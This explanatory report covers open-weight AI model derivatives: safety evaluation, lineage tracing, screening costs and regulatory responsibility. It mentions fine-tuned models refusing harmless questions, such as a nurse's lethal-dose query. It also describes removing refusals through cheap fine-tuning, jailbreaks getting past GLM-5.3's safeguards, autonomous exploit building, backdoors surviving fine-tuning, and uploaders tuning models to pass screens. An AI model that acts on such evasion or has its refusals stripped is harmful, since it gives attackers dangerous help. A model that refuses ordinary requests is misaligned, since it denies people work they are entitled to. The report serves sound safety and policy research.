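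Four derivatives in each of two larger families showed no clearer pattern. On average, the derivatives of an 8-billion-parameter Llama did 1.4 points better than their parent on harmful requests but 8.4 points worse on requests for help with hacking. Derivatives of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen did 2.3 points worse on harmful requests and about the same on hacking.

### Deliberate removal and the safety gap

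People who set out to remove refusals get much more consistent results, so a model's good refusal score does not carry over to the versions they make. Fraser and colleagues cite work by Simon Lermen and Charlie Rogers-Smith in which models that had refused every unsafe instruction refused about 1% after further training. Toh and Jain put the cost of this training at under $200 for the largest of these models, which has 70 billion parameters.

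The danger this creates depends on what harmful help the model could give if it stopped refusing. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that danger from two measurements. Knowledge, *a*, is the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking, used as a proxy for dangerous expertise. Compliance, *c*, is the share of openly dangerous requests it answers. The product *a* × *c* is the model's "effective dangerous capability", and the safety gap is that product after safeguards are removed minus the product before.

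The tests measure knowledge and compliance separately. For multiple-choice questions, the software records which of the four options the model assigns the highest probability, so it can measure knowledge even if the model would refuse to answer. To test compliance, the researchers generated 283 questions about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. They wrote no answer key, to avoid publishing a manual, and a judge model decides only whether each answer complies.

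Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama-3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion. The gap between a model's scores before and after its refusals were removed widened as the models grew. An example with invented numbers, where the score is accuracy multiplied by compliance, shows how this can happen. Removing refusals raises compliance from 0.1 to 0.95 in both a small model with accuracy 0.4 and a large model with accuracy 0.8. With refusals intact, the models look almost equally harmless, scoring 0.04 and 0.08. After removal, they score 0.38 and 0.76, so the gap is 0.34 for the small model and 0.68 for the large one.

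The product of accuracy and compliance is a crude measure. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25 on questions with four options, so even a model that knew nothing would show a gap if its compliance rose. Choosing the right option is also much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. Dombrowski and colleagues present the measure as a limited proxy, partly because a realistic set of questions with expert answers would be dangerous to publish. The finding that the gap grows with model size is more credible than any single value, because larger models do know more. It also supports the case for a tampering evaluation before release, which measures the product after modification directly.

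The open-weight model GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could do far more harm without its refusals. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic in which the model built working cyberattacks on its own. Vonk (2026) relays the main figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56. In a second test, which involved taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%.

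Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests, so an attacker may not need a modified version. Vonk estimates that removing the safeguards costs about $1,200, which is more than for older models but trivial next to the cost of developing such a model. The result would be a model that complies without those techniques. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, but the comparison somewhat favors closed models because Claude can also rely on filters on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3. However, a US government centre that tests AI models had reached a similar view of the model's ability twelve days earlier, calling it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

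### What derivatives keep

Modified models mostly keep the knowledge of the model they were built from. The safety gap exists only because removing refusals leaves that knowledge largely in place. Ordinary fine-tuning reduces general ability somewhat, as the last column of the table shows. The larger Qwen model scored 51.4 out of 100, and its four derivatives averaged 43.0, more than four fifths of the original score. The small Llama model's losses are hard to interpret because it scored only 16.9 to begin with. If a base model can write a working attack, a tester should assume that its derivatives can too, until someone shows otherwise.

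The assumption does not work in reverse, because further training can add abilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had scored zero on the test of taking control of programs. Few modifiers have Z.ai's resources, but some changes don't require them. Dombrowski and colleagues note that fine-tuning can bring back dangerous knowledge that a developer has tried to make a model unlearn. A test that finds no dangerous capability in the original model is therefore a fair estimate for a derivative trained on Welsh consultation notes but a poor one for a derivative trained on malware.

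A model's weaknesses can also survive fine-tuning. Han and Takahashi mainly set out to repair derivatives, but their method also provides evidence of how much a derivative has in common with its parent. They identified a pattern of internal activity in the official model that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, and used it to build a small adapter that strengthens refusals. They then added the same adapter, without retraining, to every derivative in the family. Resistance to harmful requests rose by an average of 8.5 points in the Llama group and 3.5 points in the Qwen group. The adapter would have been unlikely to help if fine-tuning had reorganised the derivatives' internals. The transfer was imperfect, since three of the Llama derivatives scored worse overall with the adapter.

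An attack designed for a parent model may also work on models derived from it, for the same reason. Han and Takahashi warn that anyone who reversed their adapter could use it to weaken refusals, and they plan to restrict its release.

A backdoor in a base model will probably also survive ordinary fine-tuning. The training examples would not contain the secret trigger, so training would do little to change the model's response to it. Large changes to the weights could break the backdoor by accident, but fine-tuning is not a reliable way to remove a suspected backdoor.

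Some flaws pass between models that share no weights. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, or use another model to grade its answers. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this hidden heritage in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. The trained model may pick up the other model's biases or style of refusal, but the Hugging Face tag that records a derivative's parent does not list that other model.

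A dangerous ability or flaw in a base model is strong evidence that its derivatives have it too. Finding no problems in the base model is much weaker evidence that its derivatives are safe, and a finding that it refuses harmful requests applies only if nobody has trained the model further.

### A quantized copy, a medical fine-tune and a merge

Tern's safety results are most likely to carry over to the volunteer's compressed copy, because quantizing only rounds the weights. In the simplest scheme, b bits allow 2^b evenly spaced values, so the largest rounding error is half of 1/(2^b − 1) of the range that the weights cover, or 0.2% with 8 bits, 3.3% with 4 bits and 16.7% with 2 bits. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments by Divyanshu Kumar and others in which 2-bit models were more vulnerable than 4-bit or 8-bit ones, which is consistent with their larger rounding error. It is reasonable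 to apply Tern's results to an 8-bit copy and, more cautiously, to a copy at about 5 bits like the volunteer's, but to test a 2-bit copy afresh.

Quantized copies also need fewer tests, because two people who compress the same weights with the same software and settings should usually get identical files. Anyone can verify the match by comparing the files, and a safety result for one copy then applies directly to the others. Testing one copy from each identical set could cover many of the thousands of conversions on Hugging Face. This fails if the uploader changed the model before quantizing it, as the stranger who altered Tern did.

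The clinic's medical adapter is harder to judge. Consultation notes in Welsh and English probably differ a good deal from anything Tern would have written itself, and Fraser and colleagues found that new material caused the damage. Tern's refusal score in English is therefore not good evidence of how the adapter will respond to harmful requests, least of all in Welsh. Tern's capability result is more likely to carry over, because the notes are unlikely to teach the model anything about weapons or hacking. If the adapter behaved like the Qwen derivatives in the table, however, it might lose some general competence and start refusing harmless questions, such as one from a nurse who needs to know a lethal dose in order to avoid it. The base model's safety evaluation would not have covered either problem as it affects this clinic, so the clinic has to test its own adapter, and test it again if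 it repeats the training.

Merging two models that passed safety tests can produce an unsafe one. For example, a toy model might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. It returns the input unchanged whether the weights are 1 and 1 or −1 and −1. Averaging those two versions gives weights of 0 and 0, so the merged model always returns zero. Real merges usually combine related models whose weights are close together, which is why they work at all, but averaging two models' weights still does not average their behaviour.

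Merging could also combine one parent's dangerous knowledge with the other's tendency to comply with dangerous requests. In a hypothetical case, one parent has an accuracy of 0.8 on dangerous subjects and complies with 5% of dangerous requests, while the other has an accuracy of 0.3 and complies with 90%. Their effective dangerous capabilities (accuracy times compliance rate) are 0.04 and 0.27, so both would pass a limit of 0.3. If the merged model had an accuracy of 0.7 and complied half the time, it would score 0.35 and fail. There is evidence that adding weights can change how a model responds to harmful requests. Han and Takahashi tested an older method, RESTA, which takes the difference in weights between a model with safety training and a version without it and adds that difference to a derivative. It raised the Llama group's resistance to harmful requests by 5.9 points. Adding the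 weights of a model without refusals could presumably lower it. A merged model therefore needs its own test, even if both parents did well on theirs.

### A safety card for every derivative

People who modify a model could at least state what they changed and what they tested, since earlier safety results may not carry over. Chae and colleagues propose that every open-weight model come with a safety card, a standard form separate from the usual description. It would list the model's parents and any other models that influenced its training, and describe how its maker taught it to refuse. It would also record how the model responded to direct harmful requests, disguised ones and conversations that escalate gradually, and list what nobody has tested.

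The form's results apply only to the exact release that the developer tested. Anyone who fine-tunes the model should update or replace the card and at least spot-check the most important scenarios. A merge requires a new evaluation. Anyone who modifies the model may refer to the parent's card but may not copy it. These rules are sensible given the experiments above, though Chae and colleagues report no measurements of their own on merges or fine-tunes. The rules would be too strict for an 8-bit copy made with standard software, because a reference to the parent's card and the settings used would give a user nearly all the relevant information.

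Many models are published without safety documentation, especially less popular derivatives. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found a model card for 99.6% of them. They counted safety-specific content in 75.2%, but their keywords included "capabilities" and "ecosystem", which also appear in ordinary advertising. Among Han and Takahashi's 2,688 small derivatives, an automated reader found safety documented in the descriptions of only 147, or 5.5%. Even that figure may be too high, because a note announcing the removal of refusals could count as safety documentation.

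Chae and colleagues expect critics to say that compulsory disclosure is costly and that people ignore it, as they ignore privacy notices. They reply that the readers of a safety card are technically capable and that light self-regulation may prevent heavier laws. This is convincing for companies that build products on open models, but less so for hobbyists and small clinics, who may have followed an online guide to fine-tuning and never run a safety test.

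Most honest modifiers could fill in part of the form. The volunteer knows which model Tern's small version came from and how it was compressed. The volunteer could also run a spot check on a home computer. At 20 word fragments a second and 300 per answer, SORRY-Bench's 440 requests would take under two hours. If the model fulfilled none of them, the 3/n rule would put its failure rate on similar requests below about 0.7%. But the form also has a question about which other models wrote the training data or graded the answers. The volunteer cannot know this unless Tern's developer has disclosed it, and the answer would then stay "unknown" for every later derivative. Checks for medical harm or for conversations about suicide need someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one, which the clinic has but the volunteer probably does not.

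Software could fill in the missing answers but could just as easily invent them. Chae and colleagues accept that developers have reasons to report selectively, and suggest outside audits and checks by the hosting site. These measures would bring back some of the work that inheritance was supposed to avoid, although an auditor could concentrate on widely used derivatives.

An outside developer who releases a modified model could fill in its model card more easily than anyone. An honest entry would state that the model fulfils nearly every harmful request, which would make it more appealing to people looking for such a model.

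## Testing a selection and screening the rest

Testing every model may be infeasible, but many models hardly need a test. Most have almost no users, and a large share derive from a few well-known base models. Testers could concentrate on the most downloaded models, the base models with many derivatives, or the models that look suspicious in a cheap check. Any of these approaches would save a great deal of money but miss some dangerous models.

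### Choosing the most downloaded models

In August 2026, 1.5% of the repositories on Hugging Face accounted for 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% had been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total, according to theCUBE Research. Testing the most downloaded 1.5%, about 44,400 models, would cost about $195 million at $4,400 each, the price given earlier for one pass through nine agent benchmarks. Testing the whole site would cost $13 billion.

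Testing a smaller selection would be much cheaper. Longpre and colleagues took the top 200 models in each of 265 weeks, which produced 2,875 different models that together had 49.6% of downloads. Testing them all would cost about $12.7 million, which a government could afford, but it would cover only half of downloads. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring report on open models, attributed the same 49.6% to the 200 most downloaded models, which would cost only $0.9 million to test. The percentage almost certainly comes from Longpre and colleagues, who give it for the larger group.

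Downloads are also a rough measure of use. A company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers, and automated software can download a model that nobody uses every day. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automatic tests download a small, old model. To limit the distortion, their main analysis ignores downloads of any model more than a year old.

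Testers who want to prevent serious attacks would pick the wrong models if they chose by use, even if they could measure use perfectly. Among repositories that state a model's size, models with fewer than a billion parameters have 83% of all-time downloads, and models with more than 100 billion have about 1%. GLM-5.3, the open model that built working cyberattacks in Anthropic's tests, had 410,100 downloads about a week after its release, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of notable open models. The sentence-comparison model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 gets that many in about 80 minutes at its average rate for 2026.

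Risk rises with downloads only for some kinds of harm, so testing the most popular models is a reasonable way to find bad advice but a poor way to find tools for attackers. If a chatbot with a million users gives one in 10,000 of them bad advice that costs them $1,000, the total loss is $100,000, and halving the number of users would halve it. If an altered model has only 50 users, but one of them uses it to shut down a hospital's network at a cost of $10 million, it does a hundred times as much damage. The altered model's users are also more likely to misuse it, because people who want harmful help look for models that will give it.

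Popularity also takes time to measure. Interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average and peaks almost immediately after release, according to Hugging Face's spring report, so a tester who waits for download figures will miss much of that period. Likes, which users give on a model's page, build up faster. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B collected more than 13,000 in its first month, 凤凰网 reports. The most liked models are also mostly different from the most downloaded. In 2026 only one model was in the top 25 for both, and theCUBE Research found that likes concentrate on major launches and highly visible frontier models. A tester looking for dangerous abilities would do better to choose from the most liked models than the most downloaded, or to watch what the leading developers release.

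### Choosing by family

Testers could instead examine base models thoroughly and use the results to decide how to handle their derivatives. The Interconnects index lists 817 models from 270 organisations, and running all of them through the nine benchmarks once would cost about $3.6 million. The number of separate families may be smaller. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of Hugging Face's summer report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantized or otherwise adapted versions of Chinese models.

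A dangerous ability in a base model usually remains after the model is modified, so a tester who finds one does not need to look for it again in every derivative. Testing derivatives separately then matters mainly for honest users, such as a clinic that needs to know how its own version behaves.

All this requires knowing which models descend from which. An uploader can name a model's parent in a structured header at the top of its description or in the configuration file that comes with the weights. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) combines the two sources because some parents are named in only one. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that naming a parent is optional and that no mechanism exists to verify the claim.

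Many uploaders don't say which model theirs was derived from. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analysed more than 800,000 models on Hugging Face and found that about 60% had no description or one with no useful information about the model's origin. The researchers checked 500 descriptions by hand and estimated that fewer than half of the rest named the immediate parent. The others often named only the original ancestor. So at most about one model in five had a usable record of its parent. An evaluator who knows only the ancestor can guess at a model's abilities, but can't tell whether someone removed the refusals in an intermediate version. Documentation has not improved much since. At least 36% of models had no description at all in the 2024 count, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found 33% without one a year later.

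Where the record is missing or false, the weights themselves can reveal a relationship. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, developed a method that needs neither training data nor a run of the model. A language model is a stack of blocks, each of which takes a list of d numbers, computes a correction and adds it to the list. Multiplying a block's weight matrices together gives a d-by-d matrix M that roughly describes the correction. The method splits M into two parts:

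M = (tr M / d) I + E

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged, and tr M is the sum of the numbers on M's diagonal. Training produces a sizeable identity part in any model of this kind, so that part is not evidence that two models are related. The remainder, E, is specific to one training run and carries over to models derived from it. The method compares the remainders of two models block by block and averages the similarities. The average is near 1 for related models and near 0 for unrelated ones.

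On 97 pairs of small networks, the score separated every related pair from every unrelated one, even after fine-tuning, pruning (deleting some of the weights) or quantization. It also correctly distinguished three public models related to Llama 2 from seven unrelated ones with the same design. Someone who wants to disguise a stolen model can reorder or rescale its internal units without changing its answers, but this does not affect the score.

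The method has gaps that matter for safety. It works only on models with the same number of layers and the same width. It treats a model that learned from another model's answers as unrelated to it, although the two may share some abilities as a result. The score is also symmetric, so it can show that two models are related but not which came first. Which came first is often obvious, because the developer of a famous base model published it first. The symmetry is a problem when a family has more than one possible parent, as with the raw and official Llama models.

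Other methods need only a model's answers or the probabilities it assigns to words. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives a suspected derivative and its possible parent the same random prompts and counts how often they choose the same next word fragment. If they agree significantly more often than the suspected derivative agrees with unrelated models, the test classifies them as related. On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, it found 80% to 90% of the true relationships, and 90% to 95% of the relationships it reported were correct. At that rate, it would miss 100 to 200 of 1,000 derivatives. It is most likely to miss heavily modified models, whose behaviour is also the hardest to predict from the parent's. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a similar comparison that runs each model 250 times and is meant to suggest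 relationships for closer study.

Working out from two models' answers which one descends from the other is harder. Ogawa and colleagues use the fact that fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples, and that models derived from it inherit this. Their method identified the right parent 74% of the time in family trees of up to nine models, where guessing would have succeeded about one time in six or less. But they had the actual training examples, knew every task used for fine-tuning, and had access to every model in the family. None of that is likely when a stranger uploads a model. The method also excludes merged models. For those, the declared record may be a better source, since people who merge models often list all the parents.

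Evaluators can therefore use lineage to choose which models to examine, and to find most of the derivatives to recheck when someone discovers a flaw in a base model. But they can't conclude that a model is harmless just because it appears to have no dangerous relatives.

### Short tests and scans

Short tests can work well because a model's answers to different questions are closely related. A statistical method called item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

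p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A question is most informative about θ when p is near one half, because the information it gives depends on p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a question the model gets right half the time and about 0.05 for one it gets right 95% of the time. A tester can therefore drop most of the very easy and very hard questions. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes how one team used this approach to cut MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. It also describes Flash-HELM, which runs tests that need little compute on every model and saves the detailed ones for the top candidates.

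Agent tests shrink much less, by a factor of 2 to 3.5, when the tester keeps only tasks that agents have passed 30% to 70% of the time. This follows the same principle of choosing questions of medium difficulty. Each remaining task is still a long sequence of steps with a partly random outcome, so the tester cannot drop many more without losing the ranking.

Even a correct ranking does not give a safety tester enough evidence. These methods keep the questions that best separate models. If every ordinary model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a shortened test would leave that request out, even though it would expose the one model that answers. A ranking is also relative, so the least capable model on a list may still be capable enough to do damage.

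Scanning files takes even less compute, because the scanner does not have to run the model. It can compute a file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes when any part of the file changes, to recognise exact copies of a known model. An uploader can defeat this by altering a single weight. A scanner can also look for hidden program code, since some older formats for model files can run code on the computer that opens them. This protects the user from malware but does not test how the model answers, so a model without refusals would pass.

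Scanning the weights for signs of bad behaviour is more ambitious. Ogawa and colleagues mention a backdoor detection method by Zhong and Raghunathan that relies on the base model's weights and works less well without them, so a tester would first have to work out which base model the model came from. A scan could also miss a lot, since some of the backdoors described earlier were undetectable, and in another example a tiny change in weights drastically altered a model's refusals.

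### False alarms and misses

Suppose a tester screens 100,000 derivatives with a $44 short test, then gives every flagged model the full $4,400 test. The screen flags 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, which would be a respectable performance. The table shows the results if 500 of the models are dangerous and if only 10 are. Nobody knows the true number. Casper and colleagues count thousands of models fine-tuned to disable safeguards, which makes 500 plausible, but many of those may be too weak to do much harm.

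| | 500 dangerous models | 10 dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 450 | 9 |
| Harmless models flagged | 4,975 | about 5,000 |
| Dangerous models missed | 50 | 1 |
| Share of flagged models that are dangerous | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| Cost of screening and full tests | $28 million | $26 million |
| Cost per dangerous model found | $63,000 | $2.9 million |

Fully testing all 100,000 models would cost $440 million, and the screen saves more than nine tenths of that. Most of the remaining money is spent testing harmless models that the screen flagged by mistake, because even a small percentage of the very large harmless group outnumbers nearly all of the tiny dangerous group. If 500 models are dangerous, eleven out of twelve full tests are on harmless ones. If only 10 are dangerous, the tester examines more than 500 harmless models for each dangerous one.

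Setting the screen to flag fewer models reduces false alarms but increases misses. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless models and caught only 60% of the 500 dangerous ones, the total cost would fall to about $10 million and misses would rise from 50 to 200. Which version is better depends on how much harm a miss could do. The cheaper screen may be sensible for models that give poor legal advice, but even one miss may be too many for models that can attack a power grid, since anyone can copy the missed model.

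About one in 1,900 of the models that pass the looser screen is dangerous, compared with one in 200 before screening. That should reassure a company choosing a model at random from the list, but an attacker does not choose at random. The error rates also hold only if uploaders don't try to beat the screen. Someone who has a copy of the test can keep adjusting a model until it passes, so testers would have to keep some of the questions secret and change them often. Nikolić and colleagues likewise evaluated their lineage test only against people who were not trying to evade it.

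### Random audits

A random audit means fully testing randomly chosen models, even if nothing about them looks suspicious. Its main use is to measure what the screen misses, and it does this well when problems are common. Longpre and colleagues used the same idea to check their own data. An expert reviewed a random tenth of the labels their annotators had assigned to models and found every type of label at least 90% accurate.

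Rare problems are much harder to measure this way. In the example with 500 dangerous models, 50 are among the 94,575 models that passed. Auditing 300 of the models that passed would cost $1.3 million and have an 85% chance of finding no dangerous ones. The auditor could then conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of the models that passed are dangerous, so there could still be more than 900.

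Audits become more useful when the tester samples from a smaller, riskier group. If 5% of the derivatives of a highly capable base model were dangerous but had passed the screen, 60 random tests would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Audits might also make uploaders more careful, though only those with something to lose. A company that sells a medical model would worry about a bad result, but an anonymous account could upload the file again under another name.

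### The assessment of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 16 June 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, finished assessing it 22 days later, on 8 July. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It is therefore a good example of a model that a tester would select for its abilities before anyone knew how popular it would become.

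CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used an 8-bit version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to customers, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the compression had not significantly hurt the model's performance. It tested the model's abilities on nine benchmarks. In one of them, ExploitBench, a model builds attacks from 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and gets credit for partial progress. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

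CAISI's refusal tests of GLM-5.2 show how a quick screen could go wrong. CAISI gave the model 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking. It refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. A tester who stopped there would have given the model a good mark. CAISI then gave it 10 ExploitBench tasks, with up to 300 turns for each. These tasks involve building a working attack but have no openly malicious wording, and the model never refused.

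CAISI did not test any version with the refusals removed. It describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because they cover only what an attacker can achieve through prompts. The omission probably matters little for hacking, since GLM-5.2 already complied with requests to build attacks, but it matters more for biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, but CAISI graded only whether it answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. The assessment therefore does not show how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon, with or without its refusals.

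Three weeks is fast for such a broad assessment, but it is half the six weeks for which interest in an open model typically lasts, and CAISI took another nine days to publish the results, on 17 July. An institute testing one model at a time at this pace would assess about 16 a year. It could run several assessments in parallel, but covering the 817 models in the Interconnects index would require a far larger operation. On 4 September, 58 days after CAISI finished, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which was much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 and needed its own assessment. The earlier results still applied to GLM-5.2 and were a guide to the abilities of its derivatives.

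## How to choose who is responsible, and the case of the person who fine-tunes

CAISI's assessment showed what GLM-5.2 could do, but it placed no obligation on anyone who modifies the model. Someone has to be responsible for the modified versions that are never tested, and the obvious candidate is whoever modifies the model, because they decide what to change. Whether they are a good choice depends on what they would have to do.

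### Five duties

A person who is "responsible" for a model may have to test it, disclose what they know about it, withhold or remove it, monitor how people use it, or pay for the harm it causes.

Someone who can carry out one of these duties well is often poorly suited to another. The stranger who removed Tern's refusals knows what changed and could disclose it in a sentence, whereas an outsider would have to infer it from the model's weights or answers. But the stranger can't monitor the copy, because people run it on their own laptops. Testing a model for medical mistakes in Welsh requires a clinician who speaks Welsh. An insurer can pay for harm even if it couldn't have prevented it.

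Timing also matters because people pay damages after the harm. The prospect of paying encourages care only in people who expect to be caught and have something to lose. For example, a $10 million judgment is little threat to someone with $5,000 in the bank.

### Where the criteria come from

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them. One way to do this is to make whoever could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider", pay for it. That person then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

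Suppose the Welsh clinic's adapter sometimes misreads a dose. The clinic's own doctors could check for this for $500, while Tern's developer would have to hire Welsh-speaking doctors and get access to the notes, for perhaps $5,000, so the clinic is the cheapest cost avoider. Now suppose the fault lies in Tern itself and turns up in 1,000 derivatives. Checking them all at $500 each would cost $500,000, while the developer might fix the fault once for $50,000. Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, use this reasoning to support duties on developers, since one company can then act in place of a thousand. Their argument works for faults in the base model, but when a modifier introduces the fault, the cheapest cost avoider is usually the modifier.

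Any benefits people give up to avoid an accident count as losses. If the clinic abandons its adapter for fear of being sued, its patients lose whatever benefit the adapter gave them. Calabresi's approach therefore supplies three criteria: control over the harm, the cost of acting, and the burden on legitimate use.

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should hold gatekeepers liable for other people's misconduct. A gatekeeper is a third party that can prevent misconduct by refusing its service to the wrongdoer. For example, an accountant who won't sign false accounts may stop a company from selling shares based on them. Gatekeeper liability makes sense under four conditions. Penalties on the wrongdoer must be too weak to deter the misconduct, and the gatekeeper must lack sufficient reason to refuse without liability. Its refusal must reliably stop the wrongdoer, rather than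 send them to a competitor. The law must also be able to make gatekeepers detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

The last two conditions add two more criteria, ease of evasion and knowledge of the risk. The condition about weak penalties is a reason to consider the modifier first, because the case for enlisting a website or a cloud company depends on whether rules for modifiers would work. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo describes how regulators already make large firms inspect other businesses and punish violations. This helps regulators who are short of resources, but if they design it badly, it gives private firms a great deal of unaccountable power.

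The sixth criterion, the number of actors to supervise, comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) recounts her 1996 warning that computerised societies were losing accountability, partly because of the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any of them responsible. If someone uses the stranger's copy of Tern to defraud a pensioner, the developer can point out that the original refused such requests. The stranger can say that the fraudster chose how to use the copy, and the site's operator can say that the site only stored a file. Someone else may have compressed the model without asking what was in it.

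It is better to give each party the duties it can perform, as long as a regulator can keep track of them all. If only one party were responsible, the others would have no reason to take care.

### How the modifier does on the criteria

The clinic and the stranger are both modifiers, but they come out very differently.

| Criterion | Question | The clinic | The stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the harm | Could this person prevent it? | Yes, if the adapter causes it | Partly, since others can make the same change |
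| Knowledge of the risk | Does this person know, or could they easily find out? | Knows the patients, may not know that refusals have weakened | Knows that the refusals are gone |
| Cost of acting | What would prevention cost? | Staff time for tests, repeated after each new round of training | Nothing, except giving up the project |
| Number of actors | How many people would a regulator have to supervise? | Unknown, because private adapters are invisible | At least 1,055 accounts on Hugging Face |
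| Ease of evasion | Could this person ignore the rule? | Not easily, with a fixed address and a professional reputation | Yes, with a new account or from another country |
| Burden on legitimate use | What good would the rule prevent? | Possibly a useful medical tool | Some security research and harmless uses |

The stranger knows more about the danger than the clinic does and could avoid it at no expense, so the stranger is an excellent choice under Calabresi's test. But the stranger could evade a rule, and if a regulator stopped one of the accounts that 10a Labs counted, users could turn to another. The clinic would probably obey any reasonable rule, so a demanding rule for all modifiers would mostly burden people who pose little danger.

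The number of modified models is less of an obstacle to requiring registration than to requiring full tests. About 200 new Qwen derivatives appear each day. If modifiers had to register each one, and an official spent an hour on each registration, the work would occupy about 25 officials. A large government could afford that to know who modifies what, but testing the same models fully would cost far more.

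### Three options for policymakers

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the fullest comparison of policies on "downstream developers", which it defines as anyone who modifies another developer's model, including by adding tools. Governments could regulate downstream developers directly, require the original developers to guard against modifications, or pass no new rules and rely on ordinary liability law and voluntary guidance.

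Regulating modifiers directly would let an authority act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer. Honest modifiers would also know their legal duties, which could range from registration and updated documentation to safety tests, new safeguards and incident reports. But the rules would cover a huge and varied group, and compliance costs burden small firms most, so some might leave the market or ignore the law. Modifiers may also know too little about the base model to find the risks they have created.

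Placing duties on the original developer would keep the regulated group small, but Williams and colleagues concede that many of the possible measures are impractical for open models. For example, once people have the weights, the developer can't monitor how they fine-tune the model or cut off those who break the rules.

Ordinary liability law already requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others. It can cover dangers that legislators did not foresee, and it imposes no burden where no harm occurs. But a victim must prove that the modifier's carelessness caused the injury, which is difficult when the modifier has most of the evidence. Courts also develop liability law slowly. Voluntary guidance is quick to issue and could influence what courts regard as reasonable care, but nobody has to follow it.

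Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance now, cover modification risks in any rules for original developers, and regulate modifiers directly only if harm from modified models persists. They are cautious partly because verified cases of such harm are "surprisingly scarce", which they suggest may be because it is hard to trace an injury back to a modification. If so, a government that waits for proof could wait a long time even if the harm is common. That delay is tolerable for mild harms but riskier for models like GLM-5.3, because nobody can withdraw the copies once there is proof.

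They also sketch a direct rule that would treat the clinic and the stranger differently. It would apply only to modified versions of models that the law already regulates. It would cover a modifier who knowingly and significantly weakened the safeguards, or any modifier if there was some other reason to expect an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer. That person would have to register and then show either that the risk had not risen or that they had contained it. The rule could exempt people who modify a model that its developer had shown to be harmless even without safeguards, which a tampering evaluation can help establish.

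This rule would cover the stranger but usually not the clinic. It identifies the dangerous act well but does nothing about evasion. It would also miss a clinic that accidentally weakened its model's refusals, so another law would have to protect that clinic's patients.

### Medicines, aircraft and chemicals

Williams and colleagues ask what can be learned from how governments already supervise people who alter other dangerous products. A company that wants to sell a generic drug must show that it is equivalent to the original, which in the US means having the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength, among other things. In Britain and the EU, the maker of an approved drug can make minor changes by notifying the regulator but needs approval for major ones. Similarly, someone who modifies a model could show that the derivative does as well as its base model on agreed safety tests. But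 AI has no equivalent to measuring a drug's active ingredient, since even a tiny change in the weights can greatly alter a model's behaviour.

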